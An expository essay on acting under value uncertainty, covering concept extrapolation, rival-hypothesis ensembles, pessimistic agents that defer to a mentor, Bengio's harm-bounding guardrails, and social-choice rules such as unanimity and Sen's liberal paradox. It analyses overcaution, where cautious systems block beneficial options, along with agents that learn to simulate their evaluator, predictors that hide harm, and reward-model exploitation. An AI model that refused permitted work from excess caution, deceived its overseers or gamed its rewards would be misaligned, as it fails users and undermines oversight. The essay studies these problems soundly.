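A system can notice a disagreement only if it holds hypotheses that disagree. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) show why it needs them in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other signs of death always followed. Heart surgery broke that link, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. They use the term model splintering for cases where the features bundled in a concept stop occurring together and the label no longer fits. Concept extrapolation, as they describe it, should preserve as much of the old meaning as possible after the split. They say that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, so any of them could splinter.

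Their examples from machine learning show systems picking the wrong feature from the bundle. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn only to distinguish white from green. One medical classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the drains doctors insert to treat them. In CoinRun, a platform game, designers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the designers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

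The primer contains no experiments of its own. *CoinRun* (2023) applied an algorithm called ACE to the game of that name. It calls generalising in one test environment "a good start" and suggests that the algorithm could scale to a full solution, but results from one environment cannot establish that.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested a method for producing rival hypotheses. They trained a network with several output heads, which are separate classifiers on top of shared layers. They trained every head to classify the labelled examples correctly, while pushing the heads' predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads can give opposite answers while relying on the same feature. The researchers then obtained labels for the examples where the heads disagreed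 most and kept the most accurate head.

In one test, the labelled data showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so the background alone could predict every label. Lee and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a method does worst. Their method reached 82.4 per cent with two heads, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of independently trained classifiers. On tumour images from a hospital outside the labelled data, their method was 90.4 per cent accurate, and the best rival in the comparison was 86.7 per cent accurate. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, with a worst-group accuracy of 55 per cent. In earlier results that Lee and colleagues cite, a competing method reached 81.1 per cent on those photographs when its developers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6 per cent without them.

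The method needs unlabelled examples in which the bundled features appear separately, such as a waterbird on land. Developers have no such examples for an option that a superintelligence has yet to invent, though the system might generate some by varying known cases. The last step also assumes that one head is right. For the grief pill, a designer would do better to keep all the heads that fit the evidence and treat their disagreement as a reason to abstain.

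Unlike birds or tumours, contested moral questions may have no correct label, so researchers would need many people's answers to each question to test whether a signal separates contested questions from unfamiliar ones. They would need familiar questions and new ones, with some of each on which people agree and some on which they split. They could make topics new by withholding them from training, then compare how often the system flags withheld questions on which people agree with how often it flags those on which they split. A detector that responds only to novelty would flag both about equally often.

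Labels alone may not determine which goal an agent learns, even when they are all correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer whose labels are always right during training. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. Both goals fit the training equally well, but they lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper proves that a training method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the method has no preference among agents that are equally capable in training and the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside training.

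The theorem proves only a possibility, and it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. It also assumes that people and the agent share the same concepts and that every question has a true answer. In the medical example, perfect feedback on past treatments would not distinguish an AI that approves what is good from one that approves what its evaluators would call good.

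### Extending a concept one safe step at a time

An AI's model of the world may not be organised around human concepts. Ontology identification means finding the parts of the model that correspond to a human concept, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. It would be very useful to do this automatically, using human answers on easy cases, but there is an informal argument that a safe method for doing so would imply too much to be plausible.

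Suppose the method never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not judge for themselves. For example, people can judge plans that move one part of the vault's machinery, and the method correctly approves a plan that moves two. Since its "yes" is always right, we can add this plan to the easy cases and run the method again. If we can keep doing this, the method eventually classifies every case, including a plan that takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it molecule by molecule. Whether the result is the same diamond seems to depend on what the owner wants from it, yet the method would have worked out the answer from a few plain facts about vaults. This is an argument that no such method exists, but nobody has turned it into a proof.

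The argument relies on the strong assumption that the method never gets stuck. The easy cases may contain only enough information to extend a concept a little way, and repeating the method cannot add more. The argument also requires every "yes" to be certain. If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of being right, the chance that 100 steps are all right is about 37 per cent.

Another reply is that a concept need not have a definite answer in every case. The system could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and a planner trying to keep the diamond safe could choose a plan where the answer is clearly "yes", such as leaving it in the vault. The approval rule treats human values the same way, since it requires enough clearly acceptable options but no verdict on the rest.

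The system would still have to recognise where the ambiguous region begins, and this may itself depend on values. A surgical plan might turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog could no longer digest ordinary food and would starve. Doing the same to a diamond harms nobody. If the system treats both cases as ambiguous, it gives up some harmless plans, and its designers have to think of mirror images in advance. To treat only the dog's case as ambiguous, it has to know what people want from a dog. So even a system that leaves many questions about human values unanswered needs to know a good deal about those values to tell which questions to leave.

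### When every hypothesis agrees and all are wrong

Hypotheses that come from similar training can share a mistake, as the two independently trained bird classifiers show. When Lee and colleagues used extra labels to pick the better of the two, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8 to 36.0 per cent, so neither was much better than the other. They attribute such failures to a bias towards simple features, which affects every member of an ensemble. In a more extreme case, Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions simulates the evaluator. Such agents would agree with one another and repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

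Adding more hypotheses doesn't fix this. Suppose that in a share s of cases a common flaw makes every hypothesis wrong, and that in the remaining cases each hypothesis is wrong independently with probability q. The chance that all k hypotheses are wrong together is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^k.$$

If s is 2 per cent and q is 8 per cent, three hypotheses are all wrong in about 2.05 per cent of cases and ten are all wrong in 2.00 per cent. Adding more hypotheses never brings the figure below 2 per cent.

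For values, the common flaw might be that all the readings leave out the same consideration. Suppose the AI develops a grief treatment by making thousands of digital copies of the mourner's mind, testing a different consolation on each, and deleting the copies. The mourner agrees, feels better and keeps the bond with the dead person, so the treatment is acceptable under the welfare, autonomy and attachment readings. All three leave out what happens to the copies, because no past case involved copied minds. People have barely begun to ask whether the treatment is acceptable, even though the readings agree.

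Disagreement among well-fitting hypotheses is therefore good evidence that the data leave a question open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the question is settled, and it weakens further as cases move away from the data. If the hypotheses agree on a familiar case, the system can rely on people's verdicts in many similar cases. If they agree on a new one, they may do so only because their designers built them alike. The novelty detector has a limited use here, since it could prompt a human check on the new case instead of blocking the option, as it would have blocked the new antibiotic.

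How a system picks cases for people to check also affects which mistakes they find. Lee and colleagues mostly used active querying, which asks for labels where the heads disagree most and so is unlikely to find a mistake that all the heads share. They also tried labelling random examples, which took more labels to find the best head but can reveal shared mistakes. If the heads share a mistake in 2 per cent of cases, a person who checks about 150 random cases has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The person must also recognise the mistake, and someone who has never thought about digital copies might approve the grief treatment too.

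## Choosing by the worst plausible reading

When a system's hypotheses conflict, it needs a rule for choosing what to do. Under worst-case choice, it scores each option under its least favourable plausible hypothesis and takes the option with the highest score. The approval rule compares the same lowest score with a threshold. Both rules must exclude some hypotheses, because almost any option scores badly under at least one. Designers therefore weight each hypothesis by its probability given the evidence and drop the least likely ones.

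A common method keeps hypotheses from heaviest to lightest until their total weight exceeds a cut-off β. Suppose the medical AI gives a weight of 0.60 to the welfare reading, 0.37 to autonomy and 0.03 to attachment, and the scores are the same as before.

| Cut-off β | Readings kept | Antibiotic's lowest score | Pill's lowest score | Pill at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Welfare | 8 | 30 | Approved |
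| 95 per cent | Welfare, autonomy | 7 | 4 | Approved |
| 98 per cent | All three | 6 | −8 | Refused |

The 95 per cent cut drops the only reading on which the pill is bad, and the 98 per cent cut keeps it. The system gives the pill a 3 per cent chance of being bad in both cases.

If the system can release only one treatment, worst-case choice picks the pill at the 50 per cent cut and the antibiotic at the other two. Like the average, this ranking depends on the units of the scores. If designers divide the welfare scores by ten, the pill wins at the 95 per cent cut, by 3 to 0.8.

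The verdict also depends on how finely designers divide the hypotheses. They could replace the welfare reading with 60 slightly different versions, each with a weight of 0.01. The attachment reading, at 0.03, would then rank second instead of last. The 95 per cent cut would keep it, and the system would refuse the pill.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter cut their hypotheses in this way, but their hypotheses are world-models, which predict the agent's next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each world-model a starting weight and updates it as evidence comes in. Most earlier work on avoiding unforeseen failures assumed that the environment has a limited number of states, which the agent visits repeatedly. Cohen and Hutter drop this assumption because situations rarely recur in a complex world.

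The agent also has an overseer, which Cohen and Hutter call the mentor. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, meaning a complete plan for every situation, it finds the lowest expected reward under any world-model it has kept. It selects the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. Y stands for that reward, the pessimistic value.
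3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward X that such a mentor would earn in such a world.
4. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

All values lie between 0 and 1, and Z could be drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15 per cent of the time. Because Z can be very small, the agent has some chance of deferring whenever the mentor might do better.

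Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's and the chance that it defers falls towards 0. The agent keeps asking while the mentor might still do much better, and it learns to predict the results of the mentor's behaviour by watching what follows. Once all the world-models it keeps predict those results correctly, it would adopt the mentor's behaviour if that earned more.

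These results hold only in the limit, so they do not bound how long the agent takes to catch up. General guarantees on losses over a finite time are impossible because an environment may contain traps, where one mistake does permanent damage. Work on online learning with queries obtains finite guarantees by making stronger assumptions.

The agent does not just copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

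Cohen and Hutter call their safety result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. For any event that has never happened, an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart before E, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, stays constant until then. If the agent counts the zero-reward model as plausible, any policy that causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then prefers another policy, or defers if every policy has that value.

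The remaining danger is that the doomsday model's weight falls so low that the agent drops it. This can happen only if the true model's weight falls too, and a true model rarely loses much weight. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting weight, for example, is at most one in a hundred. If w is the true model's starting weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

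$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}.$$

With w at 0.1 and $c_E$ at 0.01, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. At a β of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start helps, because the true model gains weight. If that weight reaches 0.9, a β of about 0.9999 is enough.

The theorem applies equally to good events. The first vaccination was unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first release of the grief pill might well have avoided that too. This is one source of the worry that a cautious system could do almost nothing. Like the novelty detector, the agent responds to whether an event is unprecedented, and the mentor has to judge which new events are good. The protection also ends after the first instance. If the mentor releases the pill once and the rewards continue, the doomsday model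 is wrong about that event, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the world-models and that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models. They also require that the class of world-models allow enough computation to detect E, and that the agent's rewards stay above some fixed positive level. If the class is broad enough to make the first assumption safe, nobody can calculate the weights in practice, so the agent is tractable only with very simple classes. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations would keep its caution.

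### A bound on the chance of harm

Engineers can put a guardrail around an ordinary agent, a separate check that blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high, instead of building the whole agent to be cautious. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed that a system reject any action that some plausible hypothesis links to a major harm. Like the approval rule, this protects people only if the true hypothesis is among those the system considers.

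Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the system's theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Always listening to the member who predicts the most harm is safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a likely one.

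Their first guardrail therefore looks for the most cautious theory that is still plausible. Given data D and an action x, it picks the theory τ that maximises

$$P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

the theory's weight times the chance of harm it predicts. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 and put the chance of harm at 1, 5 and 90 per cent. The products are 0.006, 0.0185 and 0.027, so the guardrail picks the last theory and works with a 90 per cent chance of harm. Averaging over the theories gives only about 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, a guardrail that averages allows the action and the cautious one blocks it.

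Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved that after enough data, the chance of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true chance. This is because once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only by predicting more harm. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data is enough, and it requires independent observations from one fixed source. An agent that learns while it acts doesn't have such data, because its own choices affect what it sees.

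Their other bound drops that requirement. Like the precedent theorem, it relies on the fact that a true hypothesis rarely loses much weight. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this figure never falls below the true chance of harm, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight. If the true theory started at 0.03 and we want 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0015. At that setting the guardrail keeps theories with only about one part in 700 of the weight, and some of these will predict harm from harmless actions.

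### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. An action's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a set limit, an explosion ends the game. The limit is close to the average reward of a typical best action, so the actions with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. The agent knows each action's features but not the list, and it starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

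A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit C, and if it blocks all ten actions, the game ends. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at several values of C.

| How the guardrail estimates the risk | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true hidden list, which a real system could not know | Near zero when C is small, frequent at 10 per cent | Generally higher than with averaging |
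| Averages over all the lists | None when C is small, frequent when C is larger | Generally below that of the guardrail that knows the list |
| Highest risk among the lists kept, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks anything | Rises with risk up to a point, then starts to fall at a C of 10 per cent |
| Highest risk among the lists kept, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
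| Highest risk among the lists kept, α near 0 | Few, because it blocks almost every action | Low, even when C is larger |
| Most cautious plausible list | Few | Low |

Even a guardrail that uses the true risks fails if its limit is too loose. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has about a 93 per cent chance of blowing up the machine. When the limit α is close to 0, the agent is safe but loses nearly all of its reward. At intermediate values, agents under the cautious guardrail sometimes earned less and caused more explosions than agents under the averaging one, and sometimes earned more and caused fewer, so the experiment does not show that the cautious guardrail is the better choice.

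With 1,024 equally likely lists, the true one starts with a weight of about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. An α of 0.0001 gives a guarantee of about 90 per cent. At larger values of α, the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a true 50 per cent chance of explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

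The game was an easy test because the true list was always among the hypotheses, and there were few enough for a computer to check them all. In a real system, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the weights and search for the cautious theory. Their open problems include limiting overcaution and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

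Bengio co-leads LawZero, a non-profit organisation that develops what it calls the Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that predicts the effects of actions but has no goals of its own. LawZero wants to use it to check other AI systems' actions and block the harmful ones.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. Developers train the predictor to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. They record most text as claims, so the system learns "someone said X" and must separately estimate whether X is true. The system withholds an answer if a guardrail finds that releasing it would raise the probability of a harmful event too much compared with withholding it.

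This guardrail uses one estimate that combines all the hypotheses, so a worrying hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight. Suppose the grief pill is certainly a harm on a reading with a weight of 0.03, and the chance of harm is otherwise 0.1 per cent. Releasing the pill raises the odds of harm about thirtyfold, and a guardrail that allows at most a doubling blocks it. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent even without the pill, the same reading would raise the odds by only about a third, and the pill would pass. The comparison also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky, like the epidemic, need separate analysis.

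The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor which systematically hides harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and the second measures how much training can increase that share. The researchers argue that both are small. For example, a predictor that lets a chatbot seriously harm 100 users might have to misjudge 100 turns in each user's conversation, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make them all. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Tests could show that dangerous predictors are common but could not,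 on their own, certify that they are rare.

The theorem leaves out human misuse and honest mistakes from lack of data. It also measures danger against the best estimate the data support, which may be wrong.

*Safety from Honesty* does not settle which values the guardrail should protect. People choose the harmful event and describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several interpretations of the description. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave open whether designers have chosen the right event, and they say the system is not guaranteed to reach moral truth. In the grief pill case, the predictor could learn that many people have called a life without grief a loss. The accuracy argument covers the fact that they said so, but not whether they are right.

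An unsigned critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects to the assumption behind the 2024 harm bounds that the true theory is among the system's hypotheses. It argues that checking this would require verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm could occur, and that anyone who could do so would hardly need the bound. It adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the assumption fails. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do show that, with independent data, weight still moves to the theories that best predict the observations when the true one is missing. But those theories may understate the harm of an action the data do not cover, so the critique is right about the bound itself.

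### Worst cases among objectives

In these systems, the hypotheses mostly concern how the world works. An older line of research applies worst-case choice to the objective. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. That evidence is good only for the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, but never thinks of lava. Many possible true objectives therefore fit the written function, including some on which crossing lava is a disaster. The robot samples these objectives and picks the route whose worst result across the sample is best. In simulated landscapes, it avoided lava that a robot following the written function literally would cross. It would also avoid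 something valuable, such as a field of diamonds, if the designer had never considered it.

Researchers later applied a similar approach to language models with ensembles of reward models. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest score any model in the ensemble gave it. When the system picked the best of many sampled answers, this almost eliminated the problem of poor answers getting high scores. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it. Reward models that started from the same pretrained model shared many of their errors, and ensembles worked better when their members' pretraining varied. Some faults still remained because every member rewarded them.

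### When the hypotheses concern values

Cohen and Hutter's doomsday model and the attachment reading each agree with their rivals about everything that has happened so far. They differ in whether later events can refute them. If E occurs and the rewards continue, the agent learns at once that the doomsday model was wrong. If someone releases the grief pill, the mourners may become calm and say they are glad they took it. The welfare reading predicts this and counts it as a success. The attachment reading can predict the same behaviour and count it as a loss, because people who no longer grieve no longer mind what they have lost. In this case, no observation before or after the release refutes either reading.

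Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem with records of harm. One theory is that the data show when harm has occurred, and another is that they show when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so more data doesn't change the ratio of their weights. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories.

This affects the two harm bounds differently. The first requires theories that make different predictions, so that the true one eventually gains the most weight. Value readings that predict the same observations violate this condition. The second bound does not need the condition and remains valid if the true reading is in the set. But the system may then stay just as cautious about the pill forever, because experience may never rule out the reading that counts against it. Cohen and Hutter's result that the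 agent catches up with its mentor does not prevent this, because it relies on a reward that the agent observes.

Some evidence about values can still narrow the set of readings. Different readings often imply different predictions about what people would say after learning more, for instance after living among people who had taken the pill. Such evidence bears directly on which reading is true if that depends on what people would say on reflection. Otherwise, the system has only learned more about people's opinions.

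A missing reading is more dangerous than an extra one because, as Bengio points out, a false hypothesis that predicts harm only makes a system too careful, while a missing true one can make it confidently wrong. An appendix to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands tails 60 per cent of the time. The system becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching for ever. Whenever one of them has more than 98 per cent of the weight, even a cut that keeps the top 98 per cent drops the other. A system that had to choose between "most people accept euthanasia" and "most people reject it" could behave like this if people were evenly split.

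Bengio suggests reducing the problem by having the system consider every theory humans have already written down, so that it could miss only what humans have also missed. This would help with the grief pill, since people have written a great deal about mourning, but it would help less with the digital copies of a mourner's mind.

When evidence cannot separate the readings, their starting weights decide the verdict. Bengio would give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, halving the weight for each extra bit. A reading that takes ten bits more to state than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. If the two agree on all the evidence, that ratio never changes, and even a rule that keeps the most likely readings until they hold 99.9 per cent of the weight would drop the longer one. "Make people feel better" is much shorter than an account of what mourners owe the dead, so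 this weighting would tend to exclude the reading that counts against the pill. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories because such theories have predicted new observations well, but value readings that predict the same observations have no such record.

Bengio's own proposal softens this, because the system can describe a known theory briefly by citing where people have written it down. The weights then partly reflect what people happen to have published. Designers could instead set each reading's weight to the share of people who hold it. But if 3 per cent of people held the attachment reading, a 95 per cent cut would exclude their reading, however strongly they objected.

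## Acting only where different people's values agree

A reading of human values that has a 3 per cent chance of being true differs from one that 3 per cent of people hold. Suppose the medical AI serves one mourner and is unsure whether the welfare, autonomy or attachment reading describes her. If it drops the least likely reading, it risks being wrong about her. If it instead serves three mourners who each hold a different one of these views, each reading is true of one of them. Further questions would only confirm that they disagree, and dropping any reading would overrule one of them.

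Most decisions involve uncertainty and disagreement together. If $V_i$ is the set of readings that fit the evidence about person i, and d is the default action, a system can require that

$$v(x) \ge v(d)\quad\text{for every person } i \text{ and every } v \in V_i.$$

This extends the approval rule to many people, still with no need to put their scores in the same units.

A unanimity rule permits an option only if every person or group counted accepts it. Economists use a related principle, the Pareto condition. In its weak form, society should rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. The strong form adds that society should prefer x if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers y, and should be indifferent if everyone is. Agreement is necessary for acting under the unanimity rule, while under the Pareto condition it is sufficient for ranking one option above another. A system can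 follow the unanimity rule without the Pareto condition, refusing to act without universal agreement but sometimes declining an option that everyone accepts.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence carry out humankind's extrapolated wishes so far as they agree, though he does not require strict unanimity. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

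Coherence, his term for strong agreement among these extrapolated wishes, grows as more people actively agree and care more strongly, and shrinks as others disagree. Yudkowsky gives less weight to wishes that are unpredictable or self-contradictory, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The system needs the least agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, and the most to steer people into a narrow range. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

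Under this rule, strong opposition from a tenth of humanity might keep the system from releasing the grief pill, but it might also lead the system to stop a company from releasing one. Stopping others from acting can impose a small group's wishes on everyone else. The low threshold for prevention is therefore safer in a system that restrains only itself, because other people remain free to act.

Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky revised it to give these rules a smaller role. He had come to see extrapolation as a starting process that would first find out what process people would want in its place. If replacing the rules took near-unanimity, the programmers' first attempt could become permanent. He kept the coherence rules mainly as possible features of a good later world. He also wrote that when people's extrapolated wishes could settle in several ways, the AI should keep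 acceptable options open and let people choose.

### What unanimity protects and what it costs

Under a unanimity rule, no one has to bear a collective decision that they would have refused. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock use the term external costs for the costs that other people's decisions impose on a person. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that the external costs a person can expect generally fall as more people must agree, and reach zero at unanimity because nobody willingly accepts a cost that they can block. Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions cost almost nothing.

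In practice, bargaining takes time and resources. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if these costs were all that mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. A person choosing a rule therefore wants to set n, the number of people who must agree, to minimise the sum of the external costs E(n) and the decision costs D(n). Suppose that in a group of 100, E is 100 − n and D is n²/150. The total is lowest, at 62.5, when 75 people must agree, and is about 66.7 when either 50 or all 100 must agree. If using an AI to consult people halved the decision costs, unanimity would become the best rule, with a total of about 33.3.

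Even if consulting people became easier, they could still hold out. A commentary on the book from Econlib, an online economics library, explains that as the required majority nears unanimity, each remaining opponent has more reason to demand a bribe, such as lower taxes. If a vaccination programme is worth 1,000 to a town and needs everyone's consent, the last resident to agree can ask for nearly the whole 1,000. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour would be harder to bluff than one that counted votes, but people who knew how it worked could still behave as if they objected. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want rules close to unanimity for decisions that threaten their established property rights, and smaller majorities for ordinary public services such as police and schools.

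The number of parties matters too. Suppose 100 parties each accept 95 per cent of options and judge independently. The share that all of them accept is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 per cent. If the parties form five blocs that vote alike, the share is $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. For 100 independent parties to leave half the options open, each would have to accept 99.3 per cent of them. People's objections usually overlap without being identical, so a realistic figure lies somewhere between these extremes.

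Unanimity also favours the default action, which needs nobody's consent. In the United States in 1800, a unanimity rule would have let a single slaveholder block abolition, although the people he enslaved had never agreed to slavery. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the country in 2000, and many of them being horrified by changes that most people now regard as progress. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people alive today.

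### Personal liberty

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the example of someone who wants pink walls when most of the community would prefer white. Sen argues that society should let the person have pink walls. A unanimity rule would protect that choice even less than majority voting, since one objecting neighbour could stop an AI decorator from painting the walls pink.

The economist Amartya Sen proved that the Pareto condition conflicts with even a very weak form of liberty, in which at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

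| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each person should decide for themselves whether to read the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which makes the ranking circular.

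A unanimity rule avoids the circle by making the outcome depend on the default. If the default is that nobody reads the book, Prude can stop Lewd from reading it in private. If the default is that Lewd reads it, both accept giving it to Prude instead, even though Prude would rather nobody read it.

One reply is that the conflict arises only because each person has preferences about what the other does. A system could ignore such preferences, but some private choices do affect others. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, propose giving a person the final say only where the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on anyone else. A stranger's distaste for pink walls presumably doesn't qualify. It is harder to say whether a widow's loss would qualify if her children all took the grief pill and she had nobody to mourn with.

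The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people may trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. If they keep their promises, they get the outcome they both prefer, and neither is forced into it.

Sen (1999) returned to the problem in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. He argued that comparing how strongly people feel cannot resolve it, because a person's claim over their private life rests on its being private. He wanted liberty and unanimous preference to limit each other, with priorities that reflect the trade-offs people themselves endorse. An AI would then need to know people's political values as well as their desires, since Prude may hate the thought of Lewd reading the book and still believe Lewd is entitled to read it.

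Whether an AI may act also depends on who has to agree. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any group of people who agree may act, from collective unanimity, under which the whole political community must authorise an action. It reads *The Calculus of Consent* as starting from collective unanimity and considers this a mistake. Under individual unanimity, an AI could supply the grief pill to adults who asked for it, whatever their neighbours thought. Individual unanimity works less well for an option that nobody can escape, such as a change to the atmosphere.

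### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can also accept the same option because they disagree. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, an international organisation would pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. Everyone else there treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. The illustrative numbers below compare each outcome with having no bridge.

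| Group | Value if the old life ends | Value if it survives | Chance the group gives to its ending | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 10 | −2 | 90% | 8.8 |
| Traditionalists | −10 | 2 | 10% | 0.8 |

Everyone wants the bridge, but no single forecast would lead both groups to want it. If they agreed on a chance above one in six, the traditionalists would oppose the bridge, and if they agreed on a chance below that, the modernisers would. Mongin argues that the organisation should not base a case for funding on this agreement. He says that a preference alone isn't a reason, and that the reasons behind these preferences conflict. An article on his work, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker case of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

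An AI could reduce the problem by sharing its forecast before asking for approval, and Yudkowsky's condition that people know more has the same purpose. But in another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because comfortable people demand more political power. "Sentimentalists" feel the reverse. If each group values the effect it likes at 5 and the other at −2, both score the bridge at 3. Mongin still thinks their agreement gives an observer no reason to build it.

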